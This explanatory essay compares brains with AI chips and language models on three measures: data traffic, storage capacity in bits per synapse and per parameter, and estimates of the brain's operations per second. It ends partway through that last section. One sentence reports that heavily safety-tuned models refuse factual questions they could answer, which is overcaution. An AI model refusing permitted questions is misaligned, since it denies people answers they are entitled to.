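The usual figure for AI chips is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its main memory and its arithmetic units. This often limits language models more than arithmetic does. To write a token, the chip needs every parameter that the model uses for that token, and only a small part of a large model fits in the fast memory next to the arithmetic units. According to Olin-Ammentorp, NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 50 megabytes of the fast memory that its units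 share, and it can stream up to 3.3 terabytes per second (TB/s) from one towards the other. Take a model with 10 billion parameters of one byte each. In a single conversation, the H100 can write at most:

3.3 × 10¹² bytes/s ÷ 10¹⁰ bytes/token = 330 tokens/s

Companies use the chip more efficiently by batching, which means running many conversations together so that each parameter read from memory is used for all of them.

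Newer chips move data faster. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gives about 8 TB/s for NVIDIA's B200 and about 22 TB/s for its successor, Rubin. A specification table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* also lists 22 TB/s for Rubin, and 1,580 TB/s for a rack of 72 chips. NVIDIA lists 800,000 TB/s for a site with 40,000 Rubin chips, which is slightly lower at 20 TB/s per chip. At eight bits per byte, a B200 can move 6.4 × 10¹³ bits/s, a Rubin chip 1.8 × 10¹⁴ and the rack 1.3 × 10¹⁶.

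The next table compares these figures with the brain's at 0.7 spikes per second per neuron. The last row assumes that each time a spike reaches a synapse, a computer reads one byte storing that synapse's strength.

| How to count the brain's traffic | Brain, bits/s | One B200 | One Rubin chip | Rack of 72 Rubin chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each spike once, at 2 bits | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | about 500 times ahead | about 1,500 times ahead | about 100,000 times ahead |
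| Each arrival at a synapse, at 2 bits | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 to 22 times behind | between slightly ahead and 8 times behind | 9 to 90 times ahead |
| Each arrival, at one byte | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ to 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 9 to 90 times behind | 3 to 32 times behind | 2 to 23 times ahead |

A single current chip is far ahead of the brain if each spike is counted once, but mostly behind if each spike is counted at every synapse it reaches. The rack is ahead in every row, but the last row is close enough that a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses and 2 spikes per second would slightly exceed the rack.

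It is just as unclear what to count on the machine's side. Spikes travel between neurons, so the links between chips might be a closer counterpart than memory. NVIDIA gives 260 TB/s for the links within a Rubin rack, about a sixth of the rack's memory bandwidth. Using that figure, the rack would still be far ahead if each spike counts once, but the brain would be ahead over most of the range in the last row.

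A lead in memory bandwidth also comes partly from how chips are built. The brain stores a synapse's strength at the synapse, so it doesn't have to be fetched. A chip stores most parameters away from its arithmetic units and rereads them for every token. In the example above, it moves 10 gigabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁰ bits, to produce a token with about 4 bits of information. Olin-Ammentorp describes alternative designs that keep parameters beside the arithmetic units and move only the changing data. Such a machine could run the same model with far less memory traffic, so it would score worse against the brain on this measure while doing the same job.

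### Adding up neurons

Multiplying one neuron's information rate by 86 billion overstates how much distinct information is present, because neurons' signals often aren't independent. If two neurons respond identically to an image and each carries 2 bits about it, the pair carries 2 bits, not 4. The total for the eye's cones is inflated in the same way. Relays also inflate the total, since a message that passes from one neuron to a second and then a third is counted three times. Counting repeats is reasonable for a measure of traffic, and a chip's bandwidth includes plenty of repetition too.

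The sum can also be too low. Suppose two neurons each fire at random half the time, but always do the same thing as each other when a light is on and the opposite when it is off. Anyone watching both neurons can tell whether the light is on, so the pair carries 1 bit about the light even though each neuron alone carries 0.

Measuring these effects directly takes an impractical amount of data. Strong and colleagues calculated that a neuron firing about 40 times a second has roughly 200,000 likely patterns in a tenth of a second, and that seeing each once would take more than three hours, so they extrapolated from shorter patterns. Two such neurons could have up to 40 billion joint patterns, and recording them all at ten a second would take more than a century.

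Entropy is better behaved than information. For the responses R₁ and R₂ of any two neurons:

H(R₁,R₂) ≤ H(R₁) + H(R₂)

Correlations between the neurons' signals can only lower their joint entropy below the sum of their individual entropies. The ceiling of 6 × 10¹¹ bits/s, which came from adding entropies, therefore holds whether or not the neurons are independent, though it still depends on the firing rate and the 3-millisecond slots. The total of 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits/s could be too high or too low.

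### Who the information is for

The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to treating spikes as a code at all. He argues that when spikes vary with a stimulus, they are informative to the experimenters, who know what they presented, but to the animal they are simply its brain's activity. His paper *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) started a debate in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, and he replied to his commentators in *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019).

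In the fly experiment, for example, Strong and colleagues could separate signal from noise because they chose the movement, repeated it and lined up the recordings. The neurons that receive H1's spikes get each sequence once, with no list of stimuli to compare it with. Brette also discusses the heart, whose cells fire faster when a person runs. An experimenter could calculate how many bits these cells carry about running speed, but it would be odd to conclude that the heart encodes speed. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, answered that this would not be a reasonable coding analysis because it uses the wrong variables. Brette replied that they need to explain what counts as reasonable for the brain.

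If Brette is right, the whole-brain total is more doubtful than the measurement from the fly. The method treats any activity that doesn't follow the stimulus as noise, so a neuron involved in remembering or planning might seem to carry little information even if its spikes strongly affect what the animal does next. For most neurons far from the senses, it isn't even clear what an experimenter should repeat. Brette accepts treating the light receptors and the optic nerve as a communication problem, since signals there flow mostly in one direction through a bottleneck. The figure of 2 bits per spike is well supported there, but extending it to 86 billion neurons is a guess.

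Some of the replies defend the metaphor as well as the mathematics. Garson argued that the metaphor helped Edgar Adrian, who studied nerves in the early twentieth century, ask how spikes relate to stimuli and discover that stronger stimuli produce faster firing. Brette answered that scientists study how air pressure relates to rain without calling it a code. *Is information theory, or the assumptions that surround it, holding back neuroscience?* (de-Wit, Ekroll and colleagues, 2019) grants much of the criticism but blames the assumptions instead of the theory. It argues that neuroscientists don't think critically enough about what the receiver and the channel are.

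Bits also have a definite meaning that other measures of spiking lack. As *Synergy in a Neural Code* explains, it is unclear what a 20 percent increase in the correlation between spike trains amounts to, whereas one extra bit doubles the system's ability to tell sensory inputs apart. And a receiving neuron doesn't need to know the stimulus for the measurement to constrain it. Let S be the stimulus, R one neuron's spikes, and Z the response of a cell that learns about S only through R. Then:

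I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;R)

The receiving cell cannot get more information about the stimulus than the spikes carry. That limit is enough for comparing traffic, though it doesn't establish what the cell does with the spikes. Brette considers the limit irrelevant to the knowledge that an organism builds up over its life.

Entropy avoids Brette's objection more simply, because one can calculate it from the spikes without referring to a stimulus. This makes the ceiling of 6 × 10¹¹ bits/s a better counterpart to memory bandwidth, which is also a count of binary digits regardless of what they mean. The memory bandwidth of a single B200 is still about 100 times that ceiling.

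## How much a brain and a language model can store

A spike lasts about a millisecond, but people remember things for decades, so the brain must store memories in something more durable. Neuroscientists generally think it stores them mostly in the strengths of synapses and partly in the properties of individual neurons.

There are two ways to estimate how much a brain can store. One is to estimate its capacity by working out how much information a synapse can hold, based on the number of strengths it can have, and multiplying by the number of synapses. The other is to add up what a person could learn in a lifetime, which gives an upper limit on what the brain actually stores. The estimated capacity is more than 10,000 times that limit, and a large language model's capacity falls between the two.

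### How many strengths a synapse can have

The number of usable synaptic strengths depends on how precisely the brain sets them. One way to measure that precision is to compare two synapses with the same history. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) does this with pairs that occur naturally. Sometimes one neuron's outgoing fibre touches the same branch of another neuron twice. Both synapses receive the same spikes and sit on the same stretch of the receiving cell, so any difference between them reflects imprecision.

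Bartol and colleagues looked for such pairs in electron microscope images of the hippocampus from three adult rats. This brain region is involved in forming new memories of facts. Their most complete reconstruction covered a block of tissue about 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses. Most of these were on spines, small knobs that stick out from the receiving branch. The volume of a spine's head is closely correlated with the strength of its synapse, so they used volume as a proxy for strength.

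The sample contained 17 usable pairs. The typical coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) between the two spine heads in a pair was only 0.083, compared with 0.39 for spines that shared a fibre but sat on different branches. Across the sample, the largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

The remaining step is to work out how many distinct sizes fit into that sixtyfold range. Bartol and colleagues counted two neighbouring sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could assign a spine to the right one 69 percent of the time. By that standard, each size has to be about 1.17 times the one below it:

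log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26 sizes

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

A stricter standard of 76 percent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold hardly changes the estimate. According to Neuroscience News, researchers had previously assumed one or two bits, which means two to four sizes. Bartol described the result as ten times more sizes than anyone had thought. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of sizes, so the new estimate of storage is only between two and five times the old one.

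Synapses often fail to transmit, so nobody could read 4.7 bits from one using a single spike. Bartol and colleagues calculated that matching strengths to within 8 percent requires averaging at least 145 spikes if the synapse transmits half the time, and about 1,300 if it transmits 10 percent of the time. At one spike a second, that takes 2.5 to 22 minutes.

The same group later repeated the analysis with information theory in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues). They found 24 distinct synapse sizes, and the Salk Institute (2024), where several of them work, reports 4.1 to 4.6 bits. These bits describe which of the 24 size categories a synapse falls into, since log₂ 24 is about 4.6, although the institute's release attributes them to each category. The number of sizes may also change with use. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces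 a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* compared rat synapses with and without a burst of stimulation that strengthens them and, as its title indicates, found a larger capacity after stimulation.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, made a lower, independent estimate of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, using published measurements from several mammals, including humans. For spine volume in the rat hippocampus, they got 2.7 to 2.8 bits. The 4.7-bit estimate is higher partly because it assumes that all 26 sizes are equally common, whereas most real spines are small. Karbowski and Urban also had no matched pairs, so they inferred the precision from how much the number of molecules supporting a spine should fluctuate. If the assumed fluctuation is off by 50 percent, their answer can change by up to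 40 percent. The matched pairs are better evidence about precision, but they come from one small region of one species. In the cerebellum, spines are so uniform in size that they carry less than half the information they could.

### From one synapse to the whole brain

With 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end of the usual range, the total is:

10¹⁴ synapses × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 59 terabytes

Zheng and Meister round to 5 bits per synapse and estimate a total of about 50 terabytes. Karbowski and Urban's figures would give 24 to 43 terabytes. With 10¹⁵ synapses, all these totals would be ten times as large.

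Zheng and Meister call their total a vast overestimate because it assumes that every possible combination of synaptic strengths would make a viable brain. It is also too high because the two synapses in each of Bartol's pairs have nearly the same strength, so the second stores almost no additional information.

Retrieval lowers the usable amount further. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach a bound based on counting states. A brain has to retrieve its memories through spikes, and how much it can store and reliably retrieve that way depends on how the network works. The April 2026 preprint *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* says that no framework existed for measuring the information held in a network's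 connections. It proposes one based on the mutual information between the connections and the data they store, but works it out only for simplified model networks.

The total also leaves out the information a brain can store in where its synapses are, which *Structural Synaptic Plasticity* counts separately from the information in how strong they are. If each synapse could have formed on any of 1,000 neurons, its location would carry up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which would triple the total. So 59 terabytes is an upper bound only on what the strengths could store.

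### Petabytes and exabytes

Published estimates of the brain's storage capacity often reach a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) gives the earlier range as 500 terabytes to 1 petabyte. That range assumes 10¹⁵ synapses storing 4 to 8 bits each, so most of the difference from 59 terabytes comes from the uncertain synapse count.

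Copying errors also affect these figures. Sharma cites Bartol and colleagues for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", but they reported 4.7 bits, or 26 states. A synapse with 4.7 states would hold only log₂ 4.7, or 2.2 bits. Sharma then adopts 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1,000 terabytes, as an order-of-magnitude figure. Even with 10¹⁵ synapses, 4.7 states would give only 280 terabytes, and the correct 4.7 bits would give 590. The mistake has little effect on that paper, which is about processing speed and doesn't use the memory figure in its main results, but anyone who recalculated the storage from its number of states would get less than half the correct total.

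Ma and Guo's own estimate is far higher, at 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes (about 7.5 exabytes). With 10¹⁴ synapses, that is about 600,000 bits per synapse. They based it on simulations of small groups of neurons rather than on synapse sizes. Different starting conditions led to different repeating patterns of activity, and they treated those patterns as stored information. But the number of patterns a network can produce is not the amount it can store. A pocket calculator can display billions of different sums without having any of them in memory. Ma and Guo also argue that the figure is reasonable because it is consistent with the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but this shows only that the figure is not physically impossible.

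### What a person could learn in a lifetime

Zheng and Meister get a much tighter limit by considering how information enters the brain. Some of it comes from the genome, which has about 3 × 10⁹ bases. Each base is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome carries 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. This is a high estimate because it assumes that every base independently controls some aspect of the brain's wiring.

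The rest comes through the senses. Zheng and Meister apply their rate of 10 bits/s to someone who memorises continuously for 100 years without sleeping:

10 bits/s × 3.2 × 10⁹ s = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 4 gigabytes

Zheng and Meister describe a person who learns for a century at the limit of a Speed Cards champion, but the champion's 17.7 bits/s would give 7 gigabytes, more than they estimate. Even at that rate, the genome and a century of learning together come to less than 8 gigabytes, thousands of times less than the capacity estimated from the brain's structure. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has plenty of room to store information inefficiently, such as by keeping the same memory in many places.

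In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult remembers about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, which averages about half a bit per second over a 70-year life. He based this on measured rates at which people take in and lose information, and on the demands of tasks that rely on memory. His figure is about one-thirtieth of Zheng and Meister's, but the two are consistent because he estimated what people retain, whereas they calculated an upper limit that nobody could reach.

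The ceiling depends on the claim that nothing enters long-term storage faster than 10 bits/s. If one ten-thousandth of the optic nerve's 100 million bits/s entered long-term storage, a century of seeing would add about 4 terabytes, a thousand times the ceiling.

Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has proposed a convincing way for this to happen, and they give an example in which the brain stored very little information from what it saw. Experimenters raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, and the animals' visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Edges normally occur at all angles across 180 degrees, but the kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees, so even a perfect adjustment amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same statistics apply everywhere in the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn them again for each location.

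This example covers one simple statistic. Learning to recognise thousands of faces, or to ride a bicycle, could involve far more information, and people can't report most of the knowledge they use to do these things. The ceiling is therefore more convincing for facts than for perceptual and physical skills.

### How many bits a parameter holds

A language model's parameters hold less information than the file storing them has room for. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much of that space a model can use.

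Ordinary text is unsuitable for this. A model that predicts a sentence well may have memorised it, or may just have learned English. Morris and colleagues therefore trained models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was one of 2,048 possibilities:

64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits per sequence

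After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to write down the same data with the model's help. A token that the model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The amount memorised is the difference:

bits memorised = bits in the data − bits still needed with the model's help

They repeated this with larger and larger datasets. Models memorised small datasets completely, but above a certain dataset size, the total amount they memorised stopped rising. The researchers took this plateau, about 3.6 bits per parameter, as the model's capacity. A model with a million parameters could hold about 3.6 million bits, or roughly 5,100 of these random sequences.

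Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision added no capacity. One caption in the paper gives a model with 6.86 million parameters a capacity of 23.9 MB, but the paper's table shows that this must mean megabits. A capacity of 23.9 megabytes would be 28 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit number can hold.

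Other experiments give lower figures. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter, using made-up facts instead of random strings. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye used Morris's definition of capacity and got about 0.785 bits per parameter for models with only two layers. Each example was a short equation with a random answer, and only the answer counted towards the total.

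Each of the three results applies to one combination of model, task and training method. Morris and colleagues had their models predict every token in a sequence, while Song and Ye's models produced one answer per example. The architectures and training schedules differed too, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most. Training may not find the best parameter settings, so Morris and colleagues regard their measurement as a lower bound on what a model could hold.

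Applying 3.6 bits per parameter to the largest models is a long extrapolation. The models trained on random data had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters is 50,000 times larger than the largest of them. Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on ordinary text, and used their capacity estimate to predict how well someone could tell whether a given passage had been in the training data. Most of the predictions were close, which gives the estimate some indirect support at that size.

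Extrapolating also assumes that training is long enough to fill the model. In Song and Ye's experiments, the time needed to memorise a dataset rose exponentially with the share of the model's capacity it took up. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data when the dataset takes up a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 when it takes up half. Large language models see most of their training text only a few times, so they may store far less than they could.

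Language models are trained on more than enough text to fill their capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, nearly the same as Zheng and Meister's ceiling for a century of human learning. At 4 bits per token, its training text contained about 2,000 times as much. In the experiments with real text, models that ran out of room memorised less about individual passages and began to learn patterns that apply to many. A trained model therefore contains a mixture of specific facts and general patterns, and we can't determine the proportions from a capacity measured with random strings.

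### A trillion parameters beside a brain

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters has a capacity of:

10¹² parameters × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10¹² bits = 450 gigabytes

Its file would take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The table sets the capacity beside the other estimates.

| Estimate | Capacity or content | Bits | Bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landauer's figure for an adult's memory | content | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
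| 100 years of learning at 10 bits/s | ceiling on content | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4 gigabytes |
| 10¹² parameters at 0.785 bits | capacity | 7.9 × 10¹¹ | 98 gigabytes |
| 10¹² parameters at 2 bits | capacity | 2 × 10¹² | 250 gigabytes |
| 10¹² parameters at 3.6 bits | capacity | 3.6 × 10¹² | 450 gigabytes |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 1.9–3.4 bits | capacity | 1.9–3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 24–43 terabytes |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits | capacity | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 59 terabytes |
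| 10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits | capacity | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 590 terabytes |

The model's 450 gigabytes is about 1/130 of the 59 terabytes for the brain, but about 114 times what a person would learn in a century at 10 bits/s. Adding the genome to what the person learns lowers the second ratio to 96.

The brain's capacity is therefore much larger than the model's. Karbowski and Urban estimate that a cubic centimetre of cortex can hold 1 to 1.5 × 10¹² bits, so the model's whole capacity would fit into about three cubic centimetres. A model that stores 3.6 bits per parameter would need about 130 trillion parameters to match 59 terabytes, which is 47 times as many as Moonshot AI gives for Kimi K3.

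The comparison with lifetime learning favours the model because it compares how much the model could store with how much a person learns. But even if only a tenth of the model's capacity held useful information, that would be 45 gigabytes, more than ten times the most a person could learn. A model could therefore quite possibly have much less capacity than a brain and still contain more information than a person could learn in a lifetime, much as Hinton claimed of GPT-4.

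### Inferring a model's size from what it knows

Outsiders can't do this calculation for models whose parameter counts are secret. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tries to estimate these counts from how many obscure facts a model can reproduce. For years he had asked new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest run at his university in China. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

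Li turned this into a test of 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many are about when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. He chose facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. Even if a model can guess that a university was founded in the past 500 years, it needs about 9 bits to store the exact year.

He gave the test to 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, so he could fit a line to them and use it to estimate any model's size from its score. To check the method, he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72 percent of models and within a factor of three for 86 percent.

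For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number active at each step, which supports using the total to calculate storage. Li also found no sign that newer models know more facts than older ones of the same size, although models of a given size have become much better at reasoning. If facts per parameter had been improving, a recent model's score would make it look larger than it is.

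Li presents the method as a lower bound on a model's size, since storing facts takes parameters. That bound is very low, because 1,400 facts at 9 bits each come to 12,600 bits, which 3,500 parameters could hold. The estimates depend instead on a pattern among public models, where those that know very obscure facts also tend to be very large. A smaller model trained on unusually thorough data about obscure subjects could break that pattern, and the method would then overestimate its size. The method probably also underestimates some models, because they refuse to answer questions they could have got right, and Li treats his figures for heavily safety-tuned models as minimums.

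His 90 percent range is about a factor of three either way, wider than the range for the usual method, which infers a model's size from its speed and price. If the test puts a model at a trillion parameters, the true number could be anywhere from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be between 150 gigabytes and 1.35 terabytes. Even the top of that range is less than one-fortieth of the structural estimate for the brain. With 330 billion parameters and Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter, the model could still hold about 33 gigabytes, or eight times what a person could learn in a century at 10 bits/s.

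## Estimates of the brain's operations per second

An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to perform per second to do what a brain does. It can't be measured directly in a brain, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic.

Carlsmith wrote his 2020 report to help Open Philanthropy judge when AI systems might be able to do various human tasks. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts, mostly in neuroscience, computer science and physics. He warns that his way of finding them may have favoured those who expect the computing requirement to be low. His figures also assume that the machine has all the memory and data transfer it needs, so they cover only the arithmetic.

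### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's machinery well enough to do the same tasks. He reasons that a process inside a cell matters to a task only if it affects the signals the cell sends out. A model therefore has to reproduce those signals, but it can simplify or leave out everything else in the cell.

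The calculation starts with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second. Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second:

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes/s = 10¹³ arrivals/s

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike/s = 10¹⁵ arrivals/s

Many of the experts Carlsmith spoke to used higher firing rates, from 1 to 10 spikes per second. But recordings may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to detect active neurons and miss those that rarely fire. Carlsmith relies more on evidence from energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron on average. At 1.8 spikes per second, its neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The 0.7 spikes per second in Olin-Ammentorp's 2025 review is within Carlsmith's range.

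The assumed firing rate explains much of the disagreement with older estimates. In an early essay, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10¹⁷ operations per second. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Carlsmith lists several such estimates, from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and points out that they differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they share a basic approach and would all be wrong if that approach were wrong.

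The next step is to decide how much arithmetic each spike arriving at a synapse requires. In the simplest model, the computer uses one FLOP to add the synapse's strength to a running total that stands for the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike is either present or absent.

A real synapse's effect also builds up and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this, and Carlsmith raises the upper figure to 100 to leave room for other complications. One of these is that synapses transmit unreliably. Drawing a random number to imitate this should be cheap, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might control the randomness in more complex ways. The two ends of the range are then:

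10¹³ arrivals/s × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ arrivals/s × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The high end of the range is 10,000 times the low end. The number of synapses and the firing rate each account for a factor of 10, and the number of operations per spike arriving at a synapse accounts for a factor of 100.

The operations don't have to be very precise. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, which are far more precise than most estimates of synaptic strength require. Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 bits per synapse is a minimum, but Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. Precision affects how the estimate compares with a chip's speed, because chips usually perform more operations per second at lower precision.

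### Firing and learning

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. This might seem cheap, since the brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons. But in the calculation above, a synapse costs nothing until a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less. A model neuron may need updating every millisecond. Carlsmith compares several models, using a round 10¹¹ neurons:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
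| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple threshold rule from artificial networks | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ |

The threshold rule outputs the neuron's summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses more equations to describe the electric currents through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith thinks this model is probably more detailed than the brain's tasks require, so he bases his upper figure on the computation it needs. Basing the estimate on a large neural network trained to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron would raise the total to about 10²¹ FLOP/s, but he doesn't treat that result as strong evidence on its own.

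The estimate must also include learning, which changes the synapses. Some changes are too slow to require much computation. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the spines on neurons' branches disappeared and formed over two weeks. Faster changes could require more. A simple rule that adjusts a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The usual way of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them, since it adds a backward pass. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP for learning for each spike that arrives at a synapse, which again gives a maximum of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

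He expects the brain's other signals to add little. Neurons release some chemicals that spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells, but a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. Glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, also take part in signalling. They are about as numerous as neurons, but according to one estimate each uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. Energy use is an imperfect guide to computation, but it would be surprising if cells that use so little energy did most of the brain's computation.

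If synapses, firing and learning each required 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total would be 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith keeps his overall range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because the inputs are too rough to justify the extra precision. The similar ranges for the three components do not independently confirm one another, because he started from one FLOP per spike arrival and then checked how much 10 to 100 FLOPs per arrival would cover.

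### How far off the range could be

The result depends heavily on charging for spikes rather than for time. If a simulation updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, even one FLOP per update gives:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 updates/s × 1 FLOP = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

The low end of this range equals the high end of Carlsmith's. He regards updating idle synapses as an engineering inefficiency that better hardware could avoid, since their strength does not change in the simple model. But timing could matter more than he assumes. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. If the whole brain needed such precision, the time steps would have to be 100 times shorter, and updating each synapse at every step would take at least 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

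The range could also be much too high. Neurons are noisy, so many of them may carry the same information, and a reliable computer wouldn't need that redundancy. Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. A program might be able to track those ten variables instead of the individual cells. Carlsmith says he would investigate this first if he had more time.

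He illustrates the danger of counting parts with NVIDIA's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle:

2 × 10¹⁰ transistors × 10⁹ cycles/s × 1 FLOP = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The chip can actually perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this overstates its power by a factor of 200,000. A neuron does more than a transistor, so the error for the brain could be much smaller, and a model that leaves out something essential would give too low a figure. Carlsmith still finds the reasons to expect a smaller requirement more convincing than the reasons to expect a larger one.

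### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method takes the operations per second of a program that does the same job as one part of the nervous system and scales that number up to the whole brain. It doesn't require a model of how neurons work.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina for this in 1988. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion, and in his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. Each of the optic nerve's million or so fibres carries the result for one patch of the image. He allowed ten detections a second, roughly the rate above which people can no longer tell separate frames apart:

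10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations/s

By his figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 and so estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

The factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain is very uncertain. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar estimated 0.4 grams, which would make the brain less than 4,000 times as heavy as the retina. Scaling by the number of neurons instead gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and scaling by synapses gives 100,000 to a million. The same estimate for the retina can therefore give from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain.

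The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate where a moving object is going, or signal that an expected stimulus has failed to appear. Based on more recent neural networks that predict the retina's output spikes, Carlsmith estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. But predicting every spike may be harder than extracting what the brain needs from the image. Researchers also haven't shown that the networks must be that large, and Carlsmith is unsure how much computation they would need for a million fibres.

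Even a program that perfectly reproduced the retina's function might be a poor guide to how much computation the rest of the brain needs. The retina probably changes less with experience than other neural tissue does, and signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction. Both differences suggest that other tissue could need more computation. Moravec argued the reverse: because vision is so important, evolution may have made the retina do more computation than average neural tissue.

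### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Image-recognition networks do something closer to what people mean by seeing. EfficientNet-B2 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and the correct category is among its top five predictions about 95 percent of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. It uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed.

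To scale this up, Carlsmith needs to know how much of the brain does the same job. He guesses that the visual cortex contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and in his middle case he assumes that 1 percent of its capacity goes to classifying images. That comes to between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the whole brain. He also assumes that a program would need 100 times as much arithmetic to match people fully, since image classifiers make mistakes that people don't and know fewer categories:

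10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

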